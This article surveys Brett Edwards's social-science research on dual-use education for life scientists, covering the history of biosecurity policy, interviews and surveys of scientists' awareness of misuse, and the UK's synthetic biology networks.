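# Brett Edwards on dual-use education and engagement with life scientists

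## Dual-use research, synthetic biology and the work of Brett Edwards

Brett Edwards is a social scientist at the University of Bath who studies how biologists, funders and governments handle the risk that someone will use biological research to cause harm. Part of his work concerns dual-use education, the courses, seminars and codes of conduct meant to make scientists notice how others could misuse their research. Governments and science academies have endorsed such education for decades. Edwards has mostly asked why making it work is hard, and his main test case has been synthetic biology, a young field that includes engineers and chemists as well as biologists.

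### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

Research or technology is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and hostile purposes. The hot-air balloon is one example. The first crewed flights took place in 1783, and Edwards (2014) recounts in *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology* that both civilian and military projects followed. By the early 1800s, armies were trying out balloons as bombers, lookout posts and transport.

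For much of the twentieth century, the term "dual-use" mainly covered equipment and materials with both civilian and military uses, such as nuclear reactors, and it did not sound sinister. After the Second World War, governments encouraged exchange between military and civilian science because it made economic sense. They used licences and export controls to decide who could buy sensitive items, and mostly left civilian research alone.

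In the early 2000s, a handful of published virus experiments raised concern about research itself. One team working on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, accidentally found a way to make the virus more virulent. Another built poliovirus from DNA sequences ordered by mail. A third revived the 1918 influenza virus using frozen human remains. Policy documents use a narrower term for such work, dual-use research of concern, which means life science research whose results someone could apply directly to do serious harm to people, agriculture or the environment. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, find the definition useful but concede that it is broad. Clear cases still seem to be rare. Edwards cites a count of at least a dozen experiments worldwide that are publicly known to have been reviewed for dual-use potential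 between 2001 and 2009, so most biologists probably never encountered one in that decade.

Biosafety guards against accidents with biological agents, while biosecurity guards against theft and deliberate misuse. For example, an air filter that keeps a virus from escaping a laboratory is a biosafety measure, and a lock that keeps someone from stealing the virus is a biosecurity measure. In practice the two overlap, because the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on their existing biosafety rules and institutions to deal with misuse.

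### Why biologists became a target of education

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and then to two US senators. Five people died. The government initially suggested that the sender was a microbiologist based in the United States, and investigators eventually traced the spores to a US defence laboratory. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes the result as a crisis for science, in which the trustworthiness of scientists was in doubt.

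Congress reacted with the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which made it a crime to possess certain dangerous pathogens without good reason, and passed further legislation in 2002. Edwards quotes the microbiologist Ronald Atlas as saying that, within five years, rules that had mainly concerned laboratory safety became rules about individual scientists, with criminal penalties.

Another, practical reason to look at people was that the usual tools of arms control work badly on germs. Edwards reproduces a comparison by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult to make, sit at a limited number of military sites and can be counted. Pathogens occur in nature, and many kinds of facility keep them for ordinary medical and industrial reasons. They also reproduce, so an inspector learns little from an inventory. If officials cannot reliably track the material,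 much depends on what scientists know and choose to do.

The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had started planning a study of the problem before the attacks. They gave its report far more attention than it would otherwise have had. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after its chair, Gerald Fink of MIT, identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would

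- make a vaccine ineffective,
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs,
- make a germ more virulent, or a harmless one harmful,
- make it spread more easily,
- change the range of species it infects,
- help it escape detection, or
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted local panels to review such experiments before they went ahead. These panels, the Institutional Biosafety Committees, already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. Much of the rest of the scheme depended on scientists voluntarily governing themselves.

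Self-governance only works if scientists know what to look for, so it depends on education. The committee held that biologists have a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism. It limited the duty to reasonable steps because no scientist can guarantee that nobody will misuse a finding. It then asked professional societies to create programmes to teach scientists about the "dual use dilemma", the conflict between doing good through research and enabling others to do harm.

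The local panels were a weak point from the start. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that monitored biological weapons research, examined how the panels recorded their reviews and how easily the public could see the records. It claimed that only 4% of the institutions it contacted showed adequate accountability. The group set that standard itself, and openness is not the same as the quality of a review, but the figure gives little reason for confidence in a system that relied on local judgement.

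Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were also moving towards education. The BWC (Edwards often writes BTWC, for Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention) has been in force since 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory could hold the same culture, but only the weapons laboratory would be breaking the treaty. The BWC has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators worked on one from the mid-1990s until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

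BWC members recognised the importance of education as early as 1986, according to the National Research Council's later account, *Recognizing the Importance of Education*, but they did not give it serious attention until much later. In 2005 they devoted a year's meetings to codes of conduct for scientists, and in 2006 they urged training for anyone with access to dangerous agents or the skill to modify them. Education and awareness-raising became a formal topic in 2008. The American delegation wanted to make dual-use education a mandatory part of graduate study in the life sciences, but the final report only noted that mandatory components could help. Within the United States, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, proposed mandatory education in 2007, but the government was still reviewing the proposal in late 2010.

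### The web of prevention

The usual argument for teaching scientists about misuse is that education is one strand of a "web of prevention", a set of measures that together should stop the misuse of biology, though none would be enough alone. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in *A Web of Prevention?*, trace the idea to Graham Pearson, who in 1993 headed the British chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. Pearson argued that no arms control agreement could be wholly effective and called for a "web of deterrence" with four elements: arms control, export controls, defensive measures, and a firm response to any state that acquired or used the weapons. He did not include education, as he was thinking largely about governments and armies. The phrase had earlier been part of NATO's nuclear doctrine.

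The idea gave scientists a larger role once the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took it up. The ICRC launched a public appeal in 2002, and in a 2003 leaflet, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, it complained that people who could help too often concentrate on one part of the solution. Its own web included scientific codes of conduct and education as well as disease surveillance, criminal law, industrial controls, public health preparedness and international law. The ICRC compared this web to fire prevention, where alarms, building rules and a fire brigade each make up for failures in the others.

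Such a web needs education because a customs officer who can stop a shipment and a guard who can protect a freezer are both unlikely to notice that an experiment has produced a dangerous result. The mousepox finding surprised even the researchers who made it. Someone working on the experiment has to recognise the danger and know whom to tell. Novossiolova and colleagues accordingly place awareness and training under the management of dual-use research, next to the physical security of laboratories.

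It is less clear what the education should consist of. Brian Rappert, a sociologist who has run many discussions with scientists on the subject, argues in a chapter summarised by Feakes and colleagues that educators have to decide who needs to know what, and how they should learn it. Those decisions cause arguments, especially when the pupils are highly trained experts who often hear that they are best left to govern themselves. Edwards has a different complaint about the web. He argues that talk of webs tends to come with optimism about cooperation and can hide how differently security officials, safety regulators and research funders reason. They may all agree that something should be done and still get in each other's way.

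### Synthetic biology and its social scientists

Synthetic biology is a group of research fields that design and build biological parts and systems, drawing on biology, engineering, chemistry and computing. Karen Polizzi, a biotechnologist at Imperial College London, describes an example in *Harnessing synthetic biology for the future of biosecurity*. Her team uses yeast to make virus-like particles, which are protein shells that resemble a virus closely enough to provoke immunity but contain none of its genetic material. The team aims to make cheaper vaccines against diseases such as rotavirus.

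Other synthetic biologists do work that looks nothing like this. Kelle (2010), in *The Debate over Synthetic Biology*, divided the field into five:

- DNA synthesis, which means making DNA to order;
- DNA-based circuits, in which genes switch one another on and off;
- minimal genomes, which keep only the genes an organism needs to live;
- protocells, simple cell-like structures built from chemicals;
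- chemical synthetic biology, which uses building blocks that natural organisms lack.

Edwards also lists five sub-fields in his thesis, but he gives DNA synthesis no separate entry and adds engineered communities of microbes. Alexander Kelle supervised the thesis, so even two people working closely together defined the field differently.

Security specialists worried most about DNA synthesis, which might let someone obtain a tightly controlled virus without getting it from a laboratory that stocks it. They also worried about "de-skilling", the possibility that cheaper and simpler tools would reduce the training a person needs to do harm. Edwards was surprised, though, by how much attention synthetic biology received compared with neighbouring fields such as nano-biotechnology. Edwards (2014), in *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology*, attributes much of this attention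 to research funders in the United States and the United Kingdom, which made engagement with possible misuse a condition of their grants. The field also took shape in the years after September 11, which probably added to the attention. Many of the broader fears were speculative, so the amount of discussion is a poor guide to the amount of danger. Edwards prefers to call these fears anxieties rather than risks.

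Funders usually handled these questions under the heading of ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), under which scientists are asked to consider the effects of their work on society. The practice goes back to the Human Genome Project, which began in the 1990s and set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for such studies. Funders have also increasingly wanted "upstream engagement", considering a technology's social effects and risks while scientists are still developing it, before there are products to regulate. Dual use was a late addition to the ELSI agenda and has had to compete with older concerns such as safety. Edwards judges that it has had a stronger place on that agenda in the United States than in Europe.

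### Edwards and Kelle

Edwards has a degree in biology and politics from Aston University (2008) and a master's in biotechnological law and ethics from Sheffield (2009), according to his profile at The Conversation. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, then funded his doctorate at Bath, awarded in September 2014, which compared American and British policy on synthetic biology. The trust also funded a three-month fellowship in 2013 at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs British legislators. In his thesis, Edwards recalls that he was frustrated early on by writing that dwelt on the ethical responsibility of individual research teams. He wanted to know why people called some technologies dual-use and not others, and what purposes the discussion served.

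He has worked at Bath since October 2010, at first in research and teaching posts. E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists him as a lecturer in security and public policy in March 2016, and the University of Bath listed him as a senior lecturer in its submission to the 2021 national research assessment. He was still in the university's politics department in July 2026, when his *Echoes of the Past* (Edwards, 2026) described a training programme there for police, emergency planners and volunteers. His publications include articles on chemical weapons in Syria and a short book, *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology* (2019).

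Kelle is a political scientist who studies the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. He taught at Bradford, Belfast and Bath, then worked at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague from 2013 to 2019. He later became a senior researcher in Berlin for the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) at the University of Hamburg, according to IFSH's *Dr. Alexander Kelle*.

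When the two wrote, most advocates of education assumed that scientists knew too little about misuse and needed to be taught about it. This view is still current. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists limited awareness as one of the difficulties and adds that many researchers may not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. If limited awareness is the main obstacle, the remedy is more and better teaching.

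But people can also know about the danger and reject the proposed response. Feakes and colleagues describe a 2006 exchange in the *Guardian* that began when Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, urged scientists to forgo risky experiments. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, replied that controls on biology were particularly foolish. He argued that natural diseases kill millions, and that a country whose students cannot study pathology abroad will not have a capable health service when the next epidemic starts. Anderson had plainly thought about misuse, and a seminar on the subject would not have changed his mind. He was not a biologist, and one letter proves little about those who are. Still, it shows why Edwards and Kelle (2012), in *A life scientist, an engineer and a social scientist walk into a lab*, had reason to question whether lack of awareness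 is the main obstacle to getting researchers to engage with possible misuse.

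## Interviews and surveys of what scientists know about misuse

Some of the evidence that scientists lack awareness came from Kelle himself. For *Synthetic Biology & Biosecurity Awareness in Europe* (2007), he interviewed leading European synthetic biologists between June and October 2007. His tables cover 20 people, although he gives the number as 18 at one point in the text. He asked them whether they had heard of six sets of proposals on the misuse of biology, and what they thought of each.

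| Source of the proposals | What it called for | Had heard of it | Could assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report (2004) | Education, and review of seven kinds of experiment | 7 | 1 |
| Lemon-Relman report (2006), also from the National Research Council | Attention to threats beyond known pathogens, including synthetic organisms | 0 | 0 |
| Declaration of the second international synthetic biology conference (2006) | Screening of orders by companies that make DNA | 12 | 3 |
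| *Synthetic Genomics* (2007), by a US think tank, MIT and the J. Craig Venter Institute | Options for controlling DNA synthesis | 10 | 2 |
| NSABB report on synthesising dangerous pathogens (2006) | Clearer guidance for DNA companies on what to screen for | 3 | 0 |
| Controlling Dangerous Pathogens project, University of Maryland | Licensing and independent review of risky research worldwide | 6 | 1 |

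The best-known item was the declaration, which synthetic biologists had written themselves. A conference talk probably helped raise the figure for *Synthetic Genomics*. One of its authors presented a draft at a conference in Zurich in June 2007, Kelle held some of his interviews during or after that conference, and two interviewees mentioned the talk.

Kelle judged this level of awareness clearly insufficient. I think his numbers support a narrower conclusion, because most of these proposals came from an American debate, and a European biologist could have thought hard about misuse without hearing of a US committee.

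Most interviewees wanted regulation somewhere between tight control and none. One suggested drawing the line at experiments with self-replicating systems, and another wanted an independent regulator like the one that oversees fertility treatment in the UK. A third argued that work on the plague bacterium was more dangerous than most synthetic biology. Kelle remarked on how many constructive ideas he heard, but he also found that many interviewees did not clearly separate biosecurity from biosafety. Of the two people who could assess *Synthetic Genomics*, one thought its options were overdone and the other thought they were too weak.

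### The 5P matrix

Kelle ended his report by asking what should come after awareness-raising. In *Ensuring the security of synthetic biology*, Kelle (2009) offered a way to look for answers. He thought existing efforts concentrated too much on companies that make DNA to order, since DNA synthesis is only one part of the field. The BWC also does not cover research. He therefore listed five points at which policy could intervene: the principal investigator (the scientist in charge), the project, the premises, the provider of genetic material and its purchaser.

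The matrix crosses these five points with seven kinds of measure, giving 35 cells: awareness-raising, education and training, guidelines, codes of conduct, regulation, national laws, and international agreements. Kelle meant the matrix to help identify which measures already exist and where others might be worth adding. He did not want policymakers to fill every cell.

He left most of the cells open, but the row for education and training might look like this:

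- **Principal investigator:** a course on the BWC and the seven experiments of concern.
- **Project:** a session in which the research team goes through a planned experiment and looks for results that someone could misuse.
- **Premises:** security training for technicians and biosafety officers.
- **Provider:** training for DNA company staff in spotting dangerous sequences and suspicious customers.
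- **Purchaser:** instruction for people who order DNA on what they must disclose about themselves and their institution.

A university ethics course would fill the first cell but do little for the other four. Ordinary safety training would help with the premises, but Kelle warns against using it unchanged for security, because safety and security sometimes conflict. For example, a clear label on a shipment of dangerous pathogens protects the people who handle it but also lets a thief identify the contents.

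By 2010 Kelle had merged the provider and the purchaser and added the public as the fifth point. In *Beyond patchwork precaution in the dual-use governance of synthetic biology* (2012), he used a governance matrix to analyse proposed measures and concluded that they amounted to "patchwork precaution". The matrix is good at exposing gaps but less helpful in deciding which ones matter, and Kelle conceded that nobody could yet make definite risk assessments for many of the threats.

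### The Dando and Rappert seminars

Malcolm Dando, of the peace studies department at Bradford, and Brian Rappert reached far more scientists than Kelle did. Their *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005) describes 25 university seminars between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one in the UK. They decided against a questionnaire because their earlier interviews had suggested that British biologists knew little about dual use. Respondents might have misunderstood the questions or taken them as a threat. They mostly took slots in departments' regular seminar series, usually with fewer than 40 people attending. Using these regular slots probably brought in some scientists who would never have volunteered for a study of biological weapons.

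Each seminar was a discussion built around slides. One set was about whether the researchers who did the mousepox experiment should have published it in a virology journal, whether they should have told *New Scientist*, and whether they should have done it at all if they had seen the danger beforehand. Later slides were about whether national oversight committees would be helpful or dangerous.

Dando and Rappert expected to find a point at which participants became uneasy. They started with the synthesis of poliovirus, which they thought few would oppose, and used the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus as an extreme case. But many participants thought this line of questioning missed the point, because somebody would eventually do the work and everyone with the right skills would then know about it. The researchers dropped the influenza slide and another about the speed of innovation.

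The researchers then tried to challenge the idea that science is inevitable. One slide contrasted the limited funding for many tropical diseases with the money recently made available for research on likely weapons agents, to show that people choose which science gets done. This tended to stop the conversation. They had more success when they waited for a participant to mention something relevant, such as research funding, and then asked how it fitted with the claim of inevitability. They also noticed that some participants thought publication posed little danger because articles give too little detail for others to repeat the work. That is hard to reconcile with the view that published knowledge spreads automatically, and contrasting the two claims got people talking.

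By June 2007 Dando had findings from 60 seminars with 1,600 life scientists in eight countries, according to Kelle's account of the Zurich conference. Dando told the conference that these scientists did not share security experts' view of the threat, did not think their own work contributed to it, and knew almost nothing about the BWC. In a CV on the website of the WFCC, an international federation of microbe collections, Dando later put the total at more than 2,500 people in 13 countries and described the results as consistent.

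The seminars are good evidence that many biologists had not considered the subject before, but weaker evidence of how many held any particular view. The researchers changed the slides as they went along, challenged people's answers, and inferred participants' views of the weapons threat from their comments instead of asking directly. For the 2005 paper, they each analysed transcripts of 17 seminars independently, which guards against one person's misreading but does not make a group discussion a reliable measure of how common a view was. More awareness would not necessarily answer the argument from inevitability, just as it would not necessarily answer Ross Anderson's objection to controls.

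### What universities taught

One plausible reason scientists had not thought about misuse is that nobody had taught them about it. James Revill, Giulio Mancini, Masamichi Minehata and colleagues looked for such teaching in online descriptions of life science degree courses and contacted staff where they could. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2010) brings their results together.

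| | Europe | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree courses examined | 142 | 57 | 197 |
| Universities | 57 | 31 | 62 |
| Courses with bioethics content | 68 | 27 | 138 |
| Courses with a biosecurity module (UK: any biosecurity content) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Courses mentioning biological weapons or the treaties against them | 21 | 6 | 11 |

The three European biosecurity modules, at universities in Poland, Austria and Sweden, were all optional. Another 36 European courses at least mentioned biosecurity, often within bioethics. Both counts are probably too low, because a course description can easily leave out a single lecture and few European staff replied to interview requests. The researchers could not tell whether more than half of the European courses mentioned dual use. In Japan, 94 courses discussed the use and potential misuse of science, so students there may have come across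 the idea without the word "biosecurity".

The Council's committee considered these surveys at a workshop in Warsaw in November 2009, with more than 60 participants from almost 30 countries. It concluded that universities had introduced very little teaching on dual use and new courses mostly depended on one committed person or a specific project. It also acknowledged that senior researchers do a lot of informal teaching in the laboratory, which a survey of courses would miss.

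Much of the committee's advice was about how to teach. It favoured active learning, in which students work on problems and spend less time listening to lectures. For example, students learning how cells make proteins could study how ricin, a poison from castor beans, interferes with the process, and then how people have used it to do harm. The committee also advised teachers to find out what students already believe, since existing beliefs can make new ones harder to accept. Dando and Rappert had encountered this problem with the belief in inevitability.

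The committee also wanted teachers to decide at the outset what students should be able to do, and then to test that. If the aim is critical thinking, a test of factual knowledge will not show whether the course worked. By this standard, Kelle's interviews measured the wrong thing for judging education, because recognising a committee's name is weak evidence that a biologist would notice a dangerous result.

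The committee recommended teaching dual use as part of responsible research conduct. Tatyana Novossiolova and Judi Sture have argued that such ethics education is essential but insufficient. A student may learn to recognise a problem and still join a laboratory where nobody discusses it or has time to deal with it.

### Recent surveys

The most detailed recent survey suggests that this is common. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one prestigious American university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in cells, viruses or living organisms. They contacted 347 people in January and February 2022, received 183 responses, and kept 127 after removing people who rushed or failed attention checks. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned most participants to questions about only one of three risks. These were laboratory accidents, deliberate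 misuse of biological material, and the release of information that others could misuse.

About 70% of respondents had received training focused on accidents, 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on information release. Most said their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered deliberate misuse or information release. Yet 82% of those asked about deliberate misuse and 93% of those asked about information release agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the issue.

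The survey also compared how often participants considered a risk with how often they thought a typical scientist in their field should. For deliberate misuse, only one of seven faculty members and one of 24 other researchers met their own standard. Career pressures may be part of the reason, as only seven participants thought these pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. Participants expected information risks to be easiest to address when designing a study and hardest when writing it up, which is a reason to raise the subject early.

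The Public Health Agency of Canada, in *Why Biosecurity and Dual-Use Awareness Matter More Than Ever* (2025), presents these results as an awareness gap and urges scientists to take training. The lack of training is real, but most of these researchers already accepted responsibility for the risks, so telling them they are responsible would add little. Only 33 to 37 people answered about each risk, and few participants worked with highly dangerous organisms. Greene and colleagues suspect that people who ignored the invitation would have been even less engaged, which is plausible but untested.

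Awareness also varies between fields. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study from 2018, scientists who worked with harmful infectious agents, and some synthetic biologists, said misuse was a regular topic in their laboratories. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues, and even among biosafety officers and managers. This fits Edwards and Kelle's objection that life scientists are not a single population who all lack awareness. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a larger survey from 2024, with 520 respondents from the United States, but they were biosafety professionals and institutional contacts, so it is a poor guide to what working scientists think.

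Calls for more education have nonetheless continued. Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023), in *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, proposed 17 competencies for students. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, from April 2026, recommends that teaching on dual-use research of concern be compulsory for students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

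None of these studies followed scientists before and after training to see whether they behaved differently. The closest evidence comes from a 2007 survey of life scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The National Academies reported considerable support for oversight run by scientists themselves and a need for clearer guidance on which research is of concern. Some respondents said they had already changed their research because of worries about misuse. According to Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness*, Ronald Atlas, who chaired the survey committee, thought this might be a responsible reaction, but he also thought some scientists might be overreacting by breaking off collaborations and excluding foreigners from their laboratories.

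## The 2012 paper and the UK's synthetic biology networks

Most plans for dual-use education were designed for working life scientists who knew too little about misuse. The committee behind the Warsaw workshop, for example, had to recommend the most effective "education internationally of life scientists on dual use issues", according to the National Academies. In 2012 Edwards and Kelle questioned whether synthetic biology has a population that fits this description.

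They started with how new fields form. Synthetic biology is "convergent", meaning it draws people from several disciplines into shared work, and nobody had examined how this affected the prospects for education. The field consists of several sub-fields and communities whose members trained in different subjects, although people often describe it as a single thing. The British institutions that fostered it often have their own norms for handling ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), so an approach that suits one may not suit another. Some synthetic biologists also work in garages and community laboratories, outside any institution that could require them to take a course. A course for life scientists would therefore miss many of the people concerned.

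### Who would take the course

Edwards describes five sub-fields in his thesis, and they have less in common than the shared name suggests.

| Sub-field | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DNA circuits | Combine standard genetic parts that switch functions on and off | Cultures that react to light much as photographic film does |
| Metabolic pathways and "chassis" cells | Move or design large sets of genes so that cells make new products | Turning one species of bacterium into another by replacing its genome |
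| Protocells | Build very simple cells to learn how life works | A Harvard laboratory that studies chemical and biological evolution |
| Unnatural components | Design proteins or genetic systems that nature lacks | A chemistry group in Bristol that designs proteins |
| Microbial consortia | Engineer groups of cells to communicate and divide up work | Research at MIT on the signals that make yeast cells kill themselves |

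The Fink report's seven experiments of concern mostly involve germs, vaccines and drugs. A chemist who builds protocells could reasonably conclude that the list doesn't apply to their work. A protein designer might think the same, although Edwards notes that experts have discussed protein engineering as a possible route to new toxins.

Engineers also brought their own way of working to the field. Drew Endy, one of its best-known advocates, wanted synthetic biologists to standardise biological parts, use them without having to understand the whole system, and split large projects into pieces that different specialists could handle separately. These ordinary engineering practices make teamwork easier. They also let someone do good work on one piece while knowing little about what the finished organism could do.

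A hypothetical team of three is building a bacterium that turns blue when well water contains arsenic. A microbiologist at a university grows the bacteria. An electrical engineer at the same university designs the genetic circuit on a computer and orders the DNA. A retired programmer tests the sensor at a community laboratory.

The microbiologist has taken biosafety training and may have heard a lecture on dual use in a bioethics module. Nobody has asked the engineer to take biosafety training, because the engineer never handles bacteria. An engineering code of ethics probably mentions public safety but not the BWC, and the engineer's only contact with biosecurity may be the DNA company's check on the order. The programmer has had a safety induction at the community laboratory and perhaps agreed to a voluntary code.

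If the same circuit could switch on a toxin instead of the blue dye, the engineer who designed the switch would be well placed to see this, but has been the least prepared of the three to think about it. A course in the biology department would have reached only one of them.

The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network, advises teachers to introduce dual use as an example of a bioethics problem, because life scientists already know other bioethical issues. This is sensible advice for teaching microbiologists, but engineers and programmers may have no background in bioethics.

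### The seven networks

Britain's research councils had a good opportunity to reach this mixed group. In 2007 the four councils for biology, engineering and physical sciences, social science, and the arts and humanities invited proposals for synthetic biology networks. They funded seven networks from 2008 to 2011 to help create a community of synthetic biologists, which Britain did not yet have. Scientists in the networks had to engage with ELSI when they designed and carried out research, whatever their training. Edwards reports that up to 5% of the public budget for the field went to social and ethical questions.

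The biology council said it was confident that British scientists would address these questions. According to Edwards, it was optimistic partly because it believed existing regulation could handle any risk that emerged, with social scientists helping to assess the ethical concerns. Funders also worried about too much regulation. A report on a meeting between the research councils and regulators warned that unnecessary rules could "strangle at birth" the benefits of synthetic biology.

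Edwards and Kelle found that the networks had paid minimal attention to dual use and had done little that visibly affected education about it. For the thesis, Edwards reviewed the networks' websites, meeting materials and project reports, and concluded that their social scientists had mostly made synthetic biologists more aware of social science, public concerns and the relevant rules. He did find some new contact with people who work on the BWC. For example, Jane Calvert, a social scientist involved with the networks, spoke at a side event during the treaty's 2011 review conference.

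Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what the ELSI work was for. Some people expected it to find and manage risks, and others expected it to explain the field to the public. Calvert and her colleague Paul Martin wanted a more ambitious collaboration, in which natural and social scientists would challenge each other's assumptions early in the research. Edwards points out that this put most of the effort into changing scientists and did much less to change the companies and regulators who would deal with the results later.

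Some of the social scientists also thought that dual use was the wrong priority. Claire Marris and Nikolas Rose argued in *New Scientist* in 2012 that talk of misuse was "speculative ethics" that distracted people from asking what synthetic biologists were actually doing and whether the public would benefit. This position is reasonable, but if the social scientists in a network set misuse aside and the biologists assume that ELSI is the social scientists' job, the network can easily end up not discussing misuse at all.

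The government relied on scientists to notice problems. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA from a British company and had it delivered to a private address in London. Officials from several departments then met to discuss DNA synthesis, but they set up no new process for spotting dangers. They expected "key organisations" to alert the government to any significant advance. This could only work if people in those organisations knew what to look for, and Edwards found no systematic effort to teach them. The National Counter Terrorism Security Office did not seriously consider dual-use education for life scientists outside military facilities until 2012, even though education was already a favoured response to the misuse of firearms and chemicals.

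### What scientists told Edwards

The thesis covers the years from 2003 to 2012. Edwards chose Britain and the United States because their policies had diverged, and he used documents, recorded interviews and dozens of informal conversations to trace how each policy came about. He kept many interviewees anonymous so they could speak frankly. He was careful to present himself as someone who wanted to understand governance, because he feared scientists would say less to a campaigner.

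American scientists and DNA companies thought the federal government might impose controls, and this pushed them to propose measures of their own. The FBI also built links with synthetic biologists and amateurs. In Britain, few people took the prospect of new security controls seriously, and there was much less debate.

Every synthetic biologist Edwards interviewed was at least somewhat aware of concerns about misuse of the field. They did not always recognise the term "dual-use", but they usually had an opinion when terrorism was mentioned. Surveys that rely on the technical term may therefore make scientists look less aware than they are, as Kelle's 2007 questions about committee reports probably did.

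Researchers who were aware of dual use did not necessarily know what to do about it. When Edwards pressed one British lead researcher on how to identify and manage the field's risks, the researcher replied, "I find it very very hard to couch these questions." Many British synthetic biologists saw dual use purely as a matter of public engagement, while others thought it might call for new kinds of risk management. A founding member of the British community complained that "anything could be dual-use", which may be true but doesn't help a student recognise specific risks.

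Another publicly funded scientist had recently co-written a paper on dual use because the funding required it. The scientist told Edwards that the issue had "all been dealt with" in 2006 and then ended the interview. Scientists who are required to engage with dual use can evidently publish on it without being very interested in it.

Edwards's interviewees were probably better informed than most of their colleagues. He found many of them through reports, conferences and recommendations, some people refused to talk, and many of the scientists had already discussed dual use with other researchers. Even so, lead researchers in the British networks varied greatly in how much they knew, which Edwards attributes to a lack of systematic education. People involved in policy also told him that scientific and security expertise were siloed. Scientists and officials often felt able to discuss only one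 part of the subject, such as terrorism or education, which suggests that some government officials need teaching too.

### Amateurs and tacit skill

University courses are least likely to reach amateur biologists, the group that most worried some security specialists. In the early 2010s amateur biology consisted mainly of a few small organisations, such as BioCurious and Genspace in the United States and a Manchester group that worked with Manchester Metropolitan University. Edwards judged their capabilities to be similar to those of a high school laboratory. Some commentators still feared that a subculture interested in making weapons might develop among them, as malicious hacker subcultures had in computing.

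Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* that such fears underrate tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practising, often beside someone more experienced, and cannot fully write down. Someone who downloads the DNA sequence of a virus still needs this skill and experienced colleagues to do anything with it.

Their examples are fairly modest. A Manchester group called MadLab tested a home-made machine for copying DNA against a commercial one, and found that the hardest part was getting samples into a gel with a micropipette, a tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn the technique.

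University students struggle too, even with expert help. In the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), teams of undergraduates from different disciplines design and build biological systems. One student hoped to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other teams in 2009 saw them repeat many failed experiments, partly because the standard genetic parts did not work reliably.

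Founders of synthetic biology had promised to make biology easy to engineer, and security specialists believed them. At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in February 2014, participants compared the field to aircraft engineering. Engineers build planes from well-understood parts, but this does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

Jefferson and colleagues do not claim that there is no threat. They also show that amateurs had begun to educate themselves. BioCurious required everyone who worked in its wet laboratory to take a safety orientation, whatever their qualifications, and a committee reviewed requests to use organisms not on an approved list. DIYbio.org helped draft a code of ethics that covered transparency, safety and peaceful purpose. In 2013 it opened a website where anyone could ask volunteer biosafety experts a question.

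The objection that making a weapon takes tacit skill weakens the argument that education might stop a novice from making one. Most novices could not make one, and a seminar would hardly deter someone determined to try. The objection does not weaken the argument for educating professionals, and may strengthen it, because people with years of laboratory practice have the skill. Investigators traced the anthrax spores used in the 2001 attacks, for example, to a defence laboratory.

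The objection is harder for Edwards and Kelle to answer because students trained in biology tended to do most of the daily laboratory work on the iGEM teams. If this is typical, a course for biologists would reach the people most able to cause harm, and it would matter less that engineers missed it.

But education is also meant to help well-meaning researchers see where a project could lead. Teams make many of the relevant choices while designing a system, when engineers have a lot of influence. An engineer might need only an hour on how to recognise a worrying design and whom to tell, much less than a microbiologist needs. The evidence about skill is also more than a decade old, so it is a poor guide to what amateurs can do now.

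### Plans for education since 2012

Edwards and Kelle ended their paper with options for a more systematic education strategy for synthetic biology. Specialists were already discussing general approaches, and the National Academies list some from the Warsaw workshop, including training the teachers and adding dual use to existing courses on bioethics or biosafety. Adding to existing courses is probably cheaper than training teachers. But if Edwards and Kelle are right about who works in the field, engineers and computer scientists would need dual-use material in the courses they already take, with teachers who can explain why it concerns them.

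Edwards returned to the subject of education in March 2022, when he, Malcolm Dando and nine others signed evidence to the British government's review of its biological security strategy. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) called for a national body to coordinate the work, with improved education as one of its first three tasks. The government had already rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a national biosecurity centre.

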